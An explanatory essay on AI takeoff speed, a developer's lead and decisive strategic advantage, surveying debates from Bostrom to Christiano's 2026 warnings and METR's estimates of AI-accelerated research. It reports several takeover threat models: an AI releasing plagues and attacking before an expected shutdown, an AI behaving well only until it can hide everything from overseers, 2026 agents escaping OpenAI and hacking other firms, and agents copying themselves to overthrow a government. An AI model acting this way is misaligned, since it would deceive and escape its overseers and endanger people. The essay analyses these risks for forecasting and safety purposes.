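# How takeoff speed and one developer's lead affect the danger of advanced AI

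## What do a takeoff, a lead and a decisive advantage mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far surpassing human experts in every field. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how long this period would last and whether one developer would stay ahead throughout. A developer may be a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a state with its own programme. The speed of takeoff and the leader's lead affect how much time people have to notice a mistake and who could exploit the resulting AI.

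AI progress could accelerate because AI can do some of the work of AI research. People write the code for new models, choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. When an AI takes over part of this work, the next AI arrives a little sooner and takes over a larger part. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, starts with a coding assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work of making its successor. An AI that could do anything a person can would do 100%.

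In a rough calculation, Davidson assumes that 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI can do all of the researchers' work, the easy ideas have been found and a doubling takes a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer with enough chips for the training could use a tenth of them to run about 100 million copies, each as productive as a human researcher. Dividing the work among the copies gives two weeks for the next doubling, though Davidson allows about a month.

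That assumes 100 million researchers can work side by side without waiting for anything, which is doubtful. Training runs take time, and new chips need factories. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) therefore separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the coding, a shortage of computing power for experiments limits progress, and further acceleration has to come mainly from better taste. New ideas also get harder to find. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh that difficulty, the result is a feedback loop called a software intelligence explosion, in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no additional chips.

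### Length, continuity and starting date

People who disagree about "fast" and "slow" takeoff may mean different things by those words. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists about a dozen meanings, some of them barely related.

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is how long the takeoff lasts. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes, hours or days. A fast takeoff now usually means one that lasts months or less, so that institutions and rivals have little time to respond. A gradual takeoff stretches over years, and weaker AI systems change the world before the strongest ones exist. Older texts call this slow or soft,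 though it need not feel slow to people living through it. In Davidson's version, AI went from being able to do a fifth of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years.

The length of a takeoff also depends on where the count begins. AI will probably be able to do a fifth of AI research before it can do a fifth of all jobs, so counting from the research milestone gives a longer takeoff. The AI Futures Project starts one of its counts when AI can replace a developer's entire coding staff, and stops at superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI whose advantage over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' advantage over the median professional. Forecasts with different endpoints are not comparable, even when both are in years.

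Takeoff is continuous if AI develops roughly as past progress would have led one to expect. Barnett uses the researcher Katja Grace's definition of a discontinuity, which is an advance well above the trend, measured by the number of years of ordinary progress it skips. A continuous takeoff can still be very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but rises without sudden jumps.

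Smooth progress can also have abrupt effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the same blog, describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The rate of improvement is the same in both years, though an observer without the right measure would see a jump.

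A forecast of when takeoff will start is usually called a timeline, and is separate from a forecast of its speed. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published by the evaluation organisation METR in February 2026, estimates when AI will do nearly all AI research. Even if that estimate is exactly right, the rest of takeoff could last three months or ten years.

When takeoff starts may still affect how fast it goes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that an early start and a slow takeoff are the safest combination, partly because an early start leaves less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that developers could suddenly put to use. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs his reasoning that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can then experiment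 on very powerful systems. One reader replied that a company cannot simply choose a slow takeoff, since the speed depends mostly on the technology. A developer that hurries to use up the overhang is betting that starting early can slow takeoff.

### Measuring takeoff by economic output

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of gradual takeoff that anyone could check against economic statistics. Takeoff is gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Christiano expects this order because a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and would already be very useful.

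World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. So in a gradual takeoff, the economy would grow extraordinarily fast for some years before output first doubled within a single year. Takeoff is fast if output doubles within one year without first completing a four-year doubling. Output might also never double within a year, which Barnett calls "no takeoff". This could happen even with superintelligent computers.

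History mostly fits the gradual pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for exceptions, in which world output doubled within some number of years before it had ever doubled within four times that number. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. Figures for the ancient world are very uncertain, and two candidates in twelve thousand years are weak evidence about a technology that could do its own research.

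Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has a more basic objection, which is that output is the wrong thing to watch. He focuses instead on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could come years before output accelerates. Growth often lags behind AI capabilities because firms have to design products, build factories, get permission to sell and bring the cost of the AI below the cost of employing people. Gaining political power may require much less. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction without showing up in the growth figures. An AI with bad aims might only have to convince its developers that their safety methods had worked.

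Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet growth in world output did not accelerate much until the nineteenth century. Critics replied that growth in the leading countries was already accelerating. By one set of estimates, Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the example was weaker than it had first seemed. But the argument about delay seems right even without this example, because the capabilities that raise output may not arrive at the same time as those that let someone seize control.

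The output test can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a government requisitions its country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI might quickly neutralise all opposition but still be too expensive to transform the economy. Output could then double over four years before it first doubled in one, which would be a gradual takeoff by Christiano's definition.

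Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow to the extent that, before the point of no return, smaller failures give warning, the AI systems in use differ from one another, people take the danger seriously, many projects share in the progress, and the world has already become visibly strange. This definition is closer to what people worry about, but it has no clear threshold. It also counts the number of leading projects as part of speed, which is awkward when studying how speed and concentration affect each other. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats jumps in capability, the speed of takeoff and the distribution of capability as separate questions, which is more useful for that purpose.

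### What it means to be ahead

A calendar lead is how much earlier the leader reaches a given capability than its closest rival. If the rival will need six months to build what the leader has today, the lead is six months. The capability gap is how much stronger the leader's AI is than the rival's at the same moment.

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a developer with a lead of between a few months and three years might keep it through a gradual takeoff and end up able to take over the world. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) retracts the central step, which confused a lead in undisclosed ideas with a lead in time. He compares the developers to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, a constant lead in time can produce a much larger gap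 in capability as progress accelerates.

A country can also have a lead when no single company does. If two American companies were level with each other and both a year ahead of any company in China, the United States would have a lead but neither company would. Kokotajlo's review quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, but Christiano doubted that a corporation could do the same. Kokotajlo replies that a corporation would not have to fight a government if it could use advanced AI to take control of one from within, through lobbying and activism, and that AI systems might have taken control of the corporation first.

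In the Situational Awareness chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner illustrates a lead between states with the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, and it destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive. The war shows how much a moderate difference in technology can do on a battlefield, but it is weaker evidence about a rival with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have.

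### Decisive advantage and the number of winners

Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination". The definition requires only the ability, so the holder might be too cautious or scrupulous to use the advantage, or might try and fail through bad luck.

The early American monopoly on the atomic bomb shows how hard it is to identify a decisive advantage, even in hindsight. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities while it rapidly built more weapons. Another replied that losing a few cities would probably not have defeated the Soviet Union, which had recovered after losing much of its territory and most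 of its manufacturing capacity to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group within the country would have found it hard to do so.

An AI could gain a decisive advantage without a fast takeoff. Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* describes an AI that is better at biological attack than humanity is at biological defence, but only moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues, then uses drone factories to build its own infrastructure. Where attack is easier than defence, a small edge in one crucial skill may be enough. The AI must also be able to rebuild, since destroying the power stations it runs on would otherwise shut it down.

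An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds the power that advanced AI gives, and multipolar if several do. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the unipolar case as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. The agency could be a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a democratic world republic. Bostrom finds such an order attractive because it could end arms races and other failures of coordination, but dangerous because no outside power could correct a bad regime. A decisive advantage makes a unipolar outcome possible but not certain. States could also create such an outcome by agreement.

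Whether a lead is large depends partly on how long the takeoff lasts. A developer with a six-month lead can complete a four-month takeoff before its nearest rival begins, but the same lead matters much less if takeoff lasts ten years. Combining a fast or slow takeoff with a large or small lead gives four situations, and people fear something different in each.

| | Large lead | Small lead |
|---|---|---|
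| **Fast takeoff** | One developer, or an AI that it can no longer control, gains a decisive advantage before anyone else can respond. | Rivals cut safety work in the last few months because even a short delay could cost them first place. |
| **Gradual takeoff** | The leader turns years of superiority into lasting economic and political control, with no single moment at which others see the need to resist. | Competition pushes many developers to hand more and more decisions to AI systems that they do not fully understand, until people can no longer take them back. |

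## How has the debate over one winner or many developed since 2015?

By 2015, most people who discussed this question started from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thought a short takeoff would probably leave a single project in control of the future.

### Bostrom's case for a single winner

The case rests on a claim about how fast an AI improves. Bostrom treated the speed as a ratio:

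rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. As the AI gets better at research, it supplies a growing share until it reaches what Bostrom called the crossover, where it contributes more than everyone else. After that, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If the effort is proportional to the AI's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

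Bostrom also expected an AI to spend little time near human level. Following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he suggested that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the one between Einstein and a superintelligence. An AI that seemed rather dim might therefore soon overtake the best scientists.

Whether one project wins depends partly on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between competitors. In past technology races, the runner-up was usually between a few months and a few years behind. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time. If it lasts decades, many others can catch up. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible, but Bostrom thought the crossover would help the leader, whose own AI would by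 then be doing most of the research. A reader's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes his view that the leader could gain a decisive advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

Caution or scruples might keep people from using such an advantage, but Bostrom thought an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back. It could use a head start of a few months to stop other systems from ever becoming a threat.

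The argument assumes that most of a project's improvement comes from inside the project. A company that buys its tools, copies published ideas and loses staff to competitors would find it harder to pull away. The economist Robin Hanson raised this kind of objection in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Hanson expected AI to resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. Gears made steam engines possible, and steam engines made railways possible, but nobody could name the day industrialisation happened. He thought AI would likewise consist of many parts that many people improved over decades. No single team would invent all of it, so no single team would own it.

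Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built roughly human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own discoveries would quickly make it superintelligent. This might take from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting. In a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he argued that past rates of progress were a poor guide. Human engineers had been doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every year and a half, but minds that ran a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He thought it would be strange if they still needed a year and a half to develop the next generation of chips.

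That is a good reason to expect acceleration, but a much weaker one to expect a takeoff that lasts only hours. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that other limits would constrain progress long before research became a million times faster. Hanson's position had a different problem, because he expected the first human-level AIs to be scans of human brains running on computers, and machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning.

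### A decisive advantage without a fast takeoff

In these arguments, a single winner usually resulted from a fast takeoff. In 2016, Sotala challenged this link with his example of an AI that releases plagues. He asked instead which skills an AI would need to win, and how good it would have to be at each compared with people.

The answer depends partly on the AI's goals. If its only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, it can tolerate any amount of destruction, so a crude weapon might be enough. An AI that cared about the people now alive would need a gentler and probably cleverer route to power. The answer also depends on how precisely a weapon can be aimed. States avoid engineered diseases partly because an epidemic could spread back to their own population. An AI has no body to infect, although it may still depend on people to keep the electricity on. If it expects its developers to shut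 it down soon, it may attack before it is sure it could rebuild.

Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who observed that attackers usually benefit from a new technology before defenders do. Schneier added that society still mostly wins, because attackers cannot do enough damage to bring down the whole system. Whether that remains true is an empirical question about particular weapons, and a small improvement in AI could change the answer.

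If attacking were easy enough, an AI could win even if it had many near-equals and no developer was far ahead of the others. So there might still be only one winner even if Hanson was right about speed. Kokotajlo (2019) reached a similar conclusion about a single developer in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, though he later retracted the central step of his argument.

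### Christiano's case for close rivals

Christiano became the best-known defender of gradual takeoff with his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expected much faster change than Hanson did. He thought the critical period would last only a few years, and that the world would change so quickly that people could easily fail to respond in time. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about what would happen before superintelligence.

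The argument starts from the observation that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. So before the first AI capable of taking over the world is built, somebody will already have built one that is almost as good.

Christiano then argues that the slightly worse AI would have nearly as large an effect on economic growth and military power. For example, before AI makes the economy grow by 100% a year, weaker AI should make it grow by perhaps 50%. In this sense, a slow takeoff brings larger changes sooner than a fast one.

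Investment should keep the steps small. Suppose a developer could raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that merely transformed the economy, because they would then have had six months of enormous profits. The same applies to weapons. If the final system would give its owner a decisive advantage, someone could have spent less earlier, gained a large military advantage and used it to take the later project's property.

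In a slow takeoff, the owner of the strongest AI would face companies and governments that had already had something almost as good for months and had grown rich and well armed with it. The outcome would depend on competition and politics among many actors, with no one in overall control. People would have time to test weaker systems and persuade governments to act. In a fast takeoff, there would be little warning, and the safety methods would have to be ready before anyone could try them out. But the one project that had the AI could apply those methods without persuading anyone else.

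Christiano considered several reasons why the steps might not be small. The best known is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The human brain is roughly three times as large as the chimpanzee brain, and humans developed mathematics and spacecraft. A similar enlargement between monkeys and chimpanzees had far less dramatic results. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it could leave a large, easy improvement unmade for a long time. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so they would make such an improvement early. He answered the objection that AI will improve itself by arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it.

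He was never certain of this. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay line by line, and the two then argued in an online chat. Yudkowsky did not dispute that a slightly worse AI would come first, but he doubted that it would have an effect on the world similar to its successor's. He pointed out that chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon, and that nobody ran a digital currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

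Yudkowsky's favourite comparison was with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split further atoms. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, the reaction dies out, and if it is 1.001 times the size, the reaction keeps growing. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might be similarly sensitive to small differences, with some AIs running out of ideas after a few improvements and slightly better ones continuing indefinitely. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* points out that AI has no obvious equivalent of the neutrons that are lost without splitting an atom. Any AI that can keep finding improvements will eventually become very capable, and the dispute is about how long that takes.

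Yudkowsky had a better argument about concealment. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave well, since its operators would probably catch it misbehaving, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. AI behaviour could therefore change abruptly even if abilities improved smoothly, and the earlier, better-behaved AI would have given people false confidence.

He also doubted that investors would fill in the gaps. AI can help design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes much longer. Yudkowsky thought regulation would similarly delay most profitable uses of moderately powerful AI, so economic growth might stay close to its trend until the day an AI took over. Investors also often do not know which line of research will pay. The Wright brothers accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program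 that beat the world's best Go players, nobody else had a medium-sized team with comparable computing power working on the same kind of system. The decisive AI might likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a huge industry.

Christiano drew the opposite lesson from AlphaGo. Earlier Go programs were often written mostly by one programmer, so a well-funded laboratory could easily leap ahead. He expected such leaps to become rare once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. He preferred to compare AI with chess programs, which had improved steadily for decades, and with computers, ships and the whole economy. Either man could make AI progress look gradual or sudden by choosing suitable examples. Only an account of how AI research works could settle the question, as Yudkowsky had concluded in 2013.

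Much of the chat was about economic growth, which turned out to be a side issue. Yudkowsky thought someone could come out of nowhere with an AI that ended the world, though he did not expect anyone to do so with an AI that earned a fortune. The world-ending AI would be the first to cross some threshold, such as possessing the real core of general intelligence or sustaining its own self-improvement. Christiano agreed that this was the real disagreement, and rejected every version of the threshold that Yudkowsky offered.

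The number of winners depends on whether a threshold exists. If it does, the first developer to cross it will be the only one past it, even if a rival is just a month behind. Otherwise, that rival's AI will be about as good as the leader's was a month earlier.

Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views both predicted ordinary, steady progress until shortly before the end, which made it hard to find something to bet on. They eventually found one thing. Yudkowsky thought it somewhat more likely than Christiano did that an AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, within days of each other. The early date slightly favours Yudkowsky's view, but Christiano would have expected two companies to succeed at almost the same time.

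Readers of the debate moved towards Yudkowsky's view but did not fully adopt it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a gradual takeoff by Christiano's definition fell by about 4% after the exchange, and stood at 69%. In a simple survey, where 1 meant strong agreement with Christiano and 9 strong agreement with Yudkowsky, the median answer moved from 5 to 7.

### What later events did to each side

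In 2021, Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, to speed up programming a great deal before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) acknowledge in their review of 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI agents could by then do software tasks that take people hours.

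The route to these systems was also fairly well known. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisited his March 2025 forecast, which had named four sources of progress: training on large amounts of data, training by reward, letting models use more computing power while they answer, and software that lets them act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026. More than one company was using them, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both close to the front. So far, nobody has needed a secret ingredient that would let one developer cross a threshold alone.

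Gradualists were less successful at predicting the pace. Todd compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had expected. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months.

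Gradualists had also hoped that smaller failures would give warning, and in 2026 they did. Yudkowsky and his co-authors describe AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and an investigation in August showed that the incident was worse than the first announcements had implied. As Christiano would have expected, the warning came from a system too weak to take over, but outsiders heard about it weeks late, which limited what they could do with it.

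The economic signs that Christiano relied on in 2018 have not appeared. World output is nowhere near doubling in four years. Yudkowsky's point about regulation and slow adoption looks right here so far, which means that one of the clearest expected signals of a gradual takeoff is missing.

### Christiano's warning in November 2026

In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three lectures in Toronto and an interview. He said he was speaking as a private citizen. In the interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months" that AI would take over or disempower humanity. He put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence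 within a year if development did not slow down.

Paul Christiano puts the odds of an AI takeover within three years near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). This estimate is one person's judgement, without a published model, but it shows how far his view has moved. In an earlier interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

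Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and METR had published new findings on how quickly AI was advancing. Christiano's main worry is that AI is taking over the work of AI research, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of the effort behind the next system. He thinks the developers would probably lose control at some point in that process.

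In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises a scenario in which a group of AI agents inside a company gains effective control of it and copies itself to computers elsewhere. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government. This scenario ends with an AI as the single winner, even if several companies are close competitors when it begins.

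Christiano still holds his earlier view. He expects AI to speed up AI research before it reaches superintelligence, and he expects a leader's advances to spread quickly to its rivals. He told Patel he was "generally very happy" with many of his past predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that, except for the timing, the world Christiano describes is close to the one Christiano might have described in 2016.

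The forecast leaves little time for the years of visible transformation that Christiano described in 2018. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output then soon doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, and the takeoff would be fast by his definition. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky that he would not put much weight on his own forecast if the upheaval came as early as 2025, because some of its assumptions would have failed. He had also always given a fast takeoff about one chance in three, so that outcome would hardly refute him.

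Christiano's view of close rivals has changed less than the conclusions he draws from it. In 2018, he saw them as the reason no one developer would win, but in 2026 he sees them as a reason a developer that recognizes danger may be unable to stop. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently broken into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company slowed down for safety, a foreign state could steal its models or methods and keep going.

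He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms, which he thinks would take at least several months and possibly six to 12. He admits that few people share this view, Constantin reports, but he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. The extra time would also help safety research, since he thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

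The range of opinion is narrower now than in 2008 or even 2021. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress and whose median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert, while Erdil put the chance at around 20%. They agreed that the difference was not very large, and that even at 20% the world needs a plan, which might have to include a treaty with China.

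## How fast is the takeoff likely to be?

Whether takeoff lasts months or years depends mainly on what happens once AI can do AI research without people. Each improvement in AI software then lets a developer run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. Progress accelerates only if this workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement.

### Returns to research

This balance is described by r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency means how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power. After automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and gradually slows if it is below 1.

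Suppose that when AI takes over AI software research, people have already done 100 units of it, and the AI can do 10 units a month. Doubling the total takes another 100 units, or ten months. If r is 2, software efficiency has then doubled twice, so the same chips do 40 units a month. Doubling the total again takes 200 units, or five months. If r is one half, efficiency has risen by only about 40%, and the same 200 units take 14 months.

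The table gives the length, in months, of each doubling of total effort. For simplicity, each gain in efficiency arrives at the end of a doubling.

| Doubling of total research effort | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Third | 2.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fourth | 1.25 | 10 | 28 |

If r stayed at 2, software efficiency would double infinitely many times in the ten months after the first doubling. No AI can become infinitely efficient, so r must fall at some point. If r were one half, software efficiency would double after about two years, then after another four, then another eight.

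Automation produces an initial burst of progress even if r is low. The first doubling takes ten months, whereas a human staff managing one unit a month would have needed more than eight years. The value of r determines whether the burst continues.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, estimated these returns from evidence on how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms. They drew heavily on earlier estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, and concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Their argument assumes an AI that can handle the whole development cycle, which Forethought's summary describes as running from formulating research questions and designing experiments to testing and refining the new systems.

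Estimates of r are unreliable because developers were hiring more people and buying more chips at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much of the past improvement came from the people. Small errors in r also matter a great deal. If r is 1.1, each doubling of effort takes about 7% less time than the one before, and if r is 0.9, about 7% more. A developer in the first case is heading for an explosion and one in the second is not, but the two would look much alike for two or three years.

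### What could slow the loop

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a standard economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In this model, making researchers nine times as productive only triples the pace of discovery, because the number of experiments stays the same.

That would be enough to stop the acceleration in the table's r = 2 column. Software that is four times as efficient supplies four times the labour, but with the same number of experiments it produces only twice as much research. The next doubling needs twice as much research as the last, so it still takes ten months.

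Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run four times as many experiments, the acceleration returns. This works well for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but less well for ideas whose value shows only in the largest models, since a developer that keeps building larger models also keeps raising the compute needed to test them.

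Some tasks may also resist automation. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly but people still needed their usual time for the remaining tenth, research could become at most ten times as fast. Anthropic, for example, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) pointed out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. On standard assumptions, and if a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old, coding agents still more than doubled each researcher's output.

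That last condition may not hold. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests on a popular benchmark. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report of a study in which firms using coding agents wrote more code but didn't finish more software, because the time people needed for review offset the gains.

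Developers also need months to train a large model from scratch, and many improvements have no effect until a new model is trained. Eth and Davidson suggest that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, if algorithms become four times as efficient, the next model could get twice as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) in half the time. Training would then get shorter as algorithms improved, but each new model would be a smaller step. When the AI Futures Project added retraining to its forecasting model in mid-2026, its estimated probability of a very fast takeoff fell. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, also allowed a one-in-four chance that unmodelled delays would prevent AI from advancing from automated coding to expert level in less than six months.

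If the software loop does fade, better and more plentiful chips could still drive progress. Davidson's 2023 model, which produced the three-year takeoff described earlier, relied largely on growth in effective compute from better software, AI's help with chip research and rising spending on chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops. New chip designs need new production lines, and more chips need more factories. A takeoff that had to wait for them would probably last years.

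### How much AI already speeds up research

It is hard to measure how much AI already contributes to AI research. METR (2026) noted in July that most benchmarks of AI research have no good human baseline and many of their problems resemble textbook exercises more than frontier research. It is also very difficult to run an accurate controlled comparison of researchers with and without AI.

METR therefore tried to measure the overall pace of progress from inside a developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate applies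 to well-specified tasks. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. By this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR had seen stronger evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR's staff had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% on trust.

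The result surprised many researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, calculated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training, but growth in computing power had not sped up. Algorithms would therefore have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Because the need to run experiments limits that improvement, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas have also become harder to find during months of faster progress, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now work ten times as fast.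 Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

Cotra writes that if this speed-up keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same calculation implies that progress is hard to accelerate. Researchers who work ten times as fast only double the rate of progress, and keeping it doubled takes a larger speed-up every month. The calculation also squares an uncertain estimate of the acceleration, so if the true figure is 1.3 times, the implied speed-up of researchers is far smaller than tenfold.

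A less dramatic explanation for the data is that OpenAI and Anthropic may each have had one similar speed-up, for the same reason, at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody then thought that AI agents were doing the research. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025.

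Epoch AI, a research group, gives this explanation some support. It found in April 2026 that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was a test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

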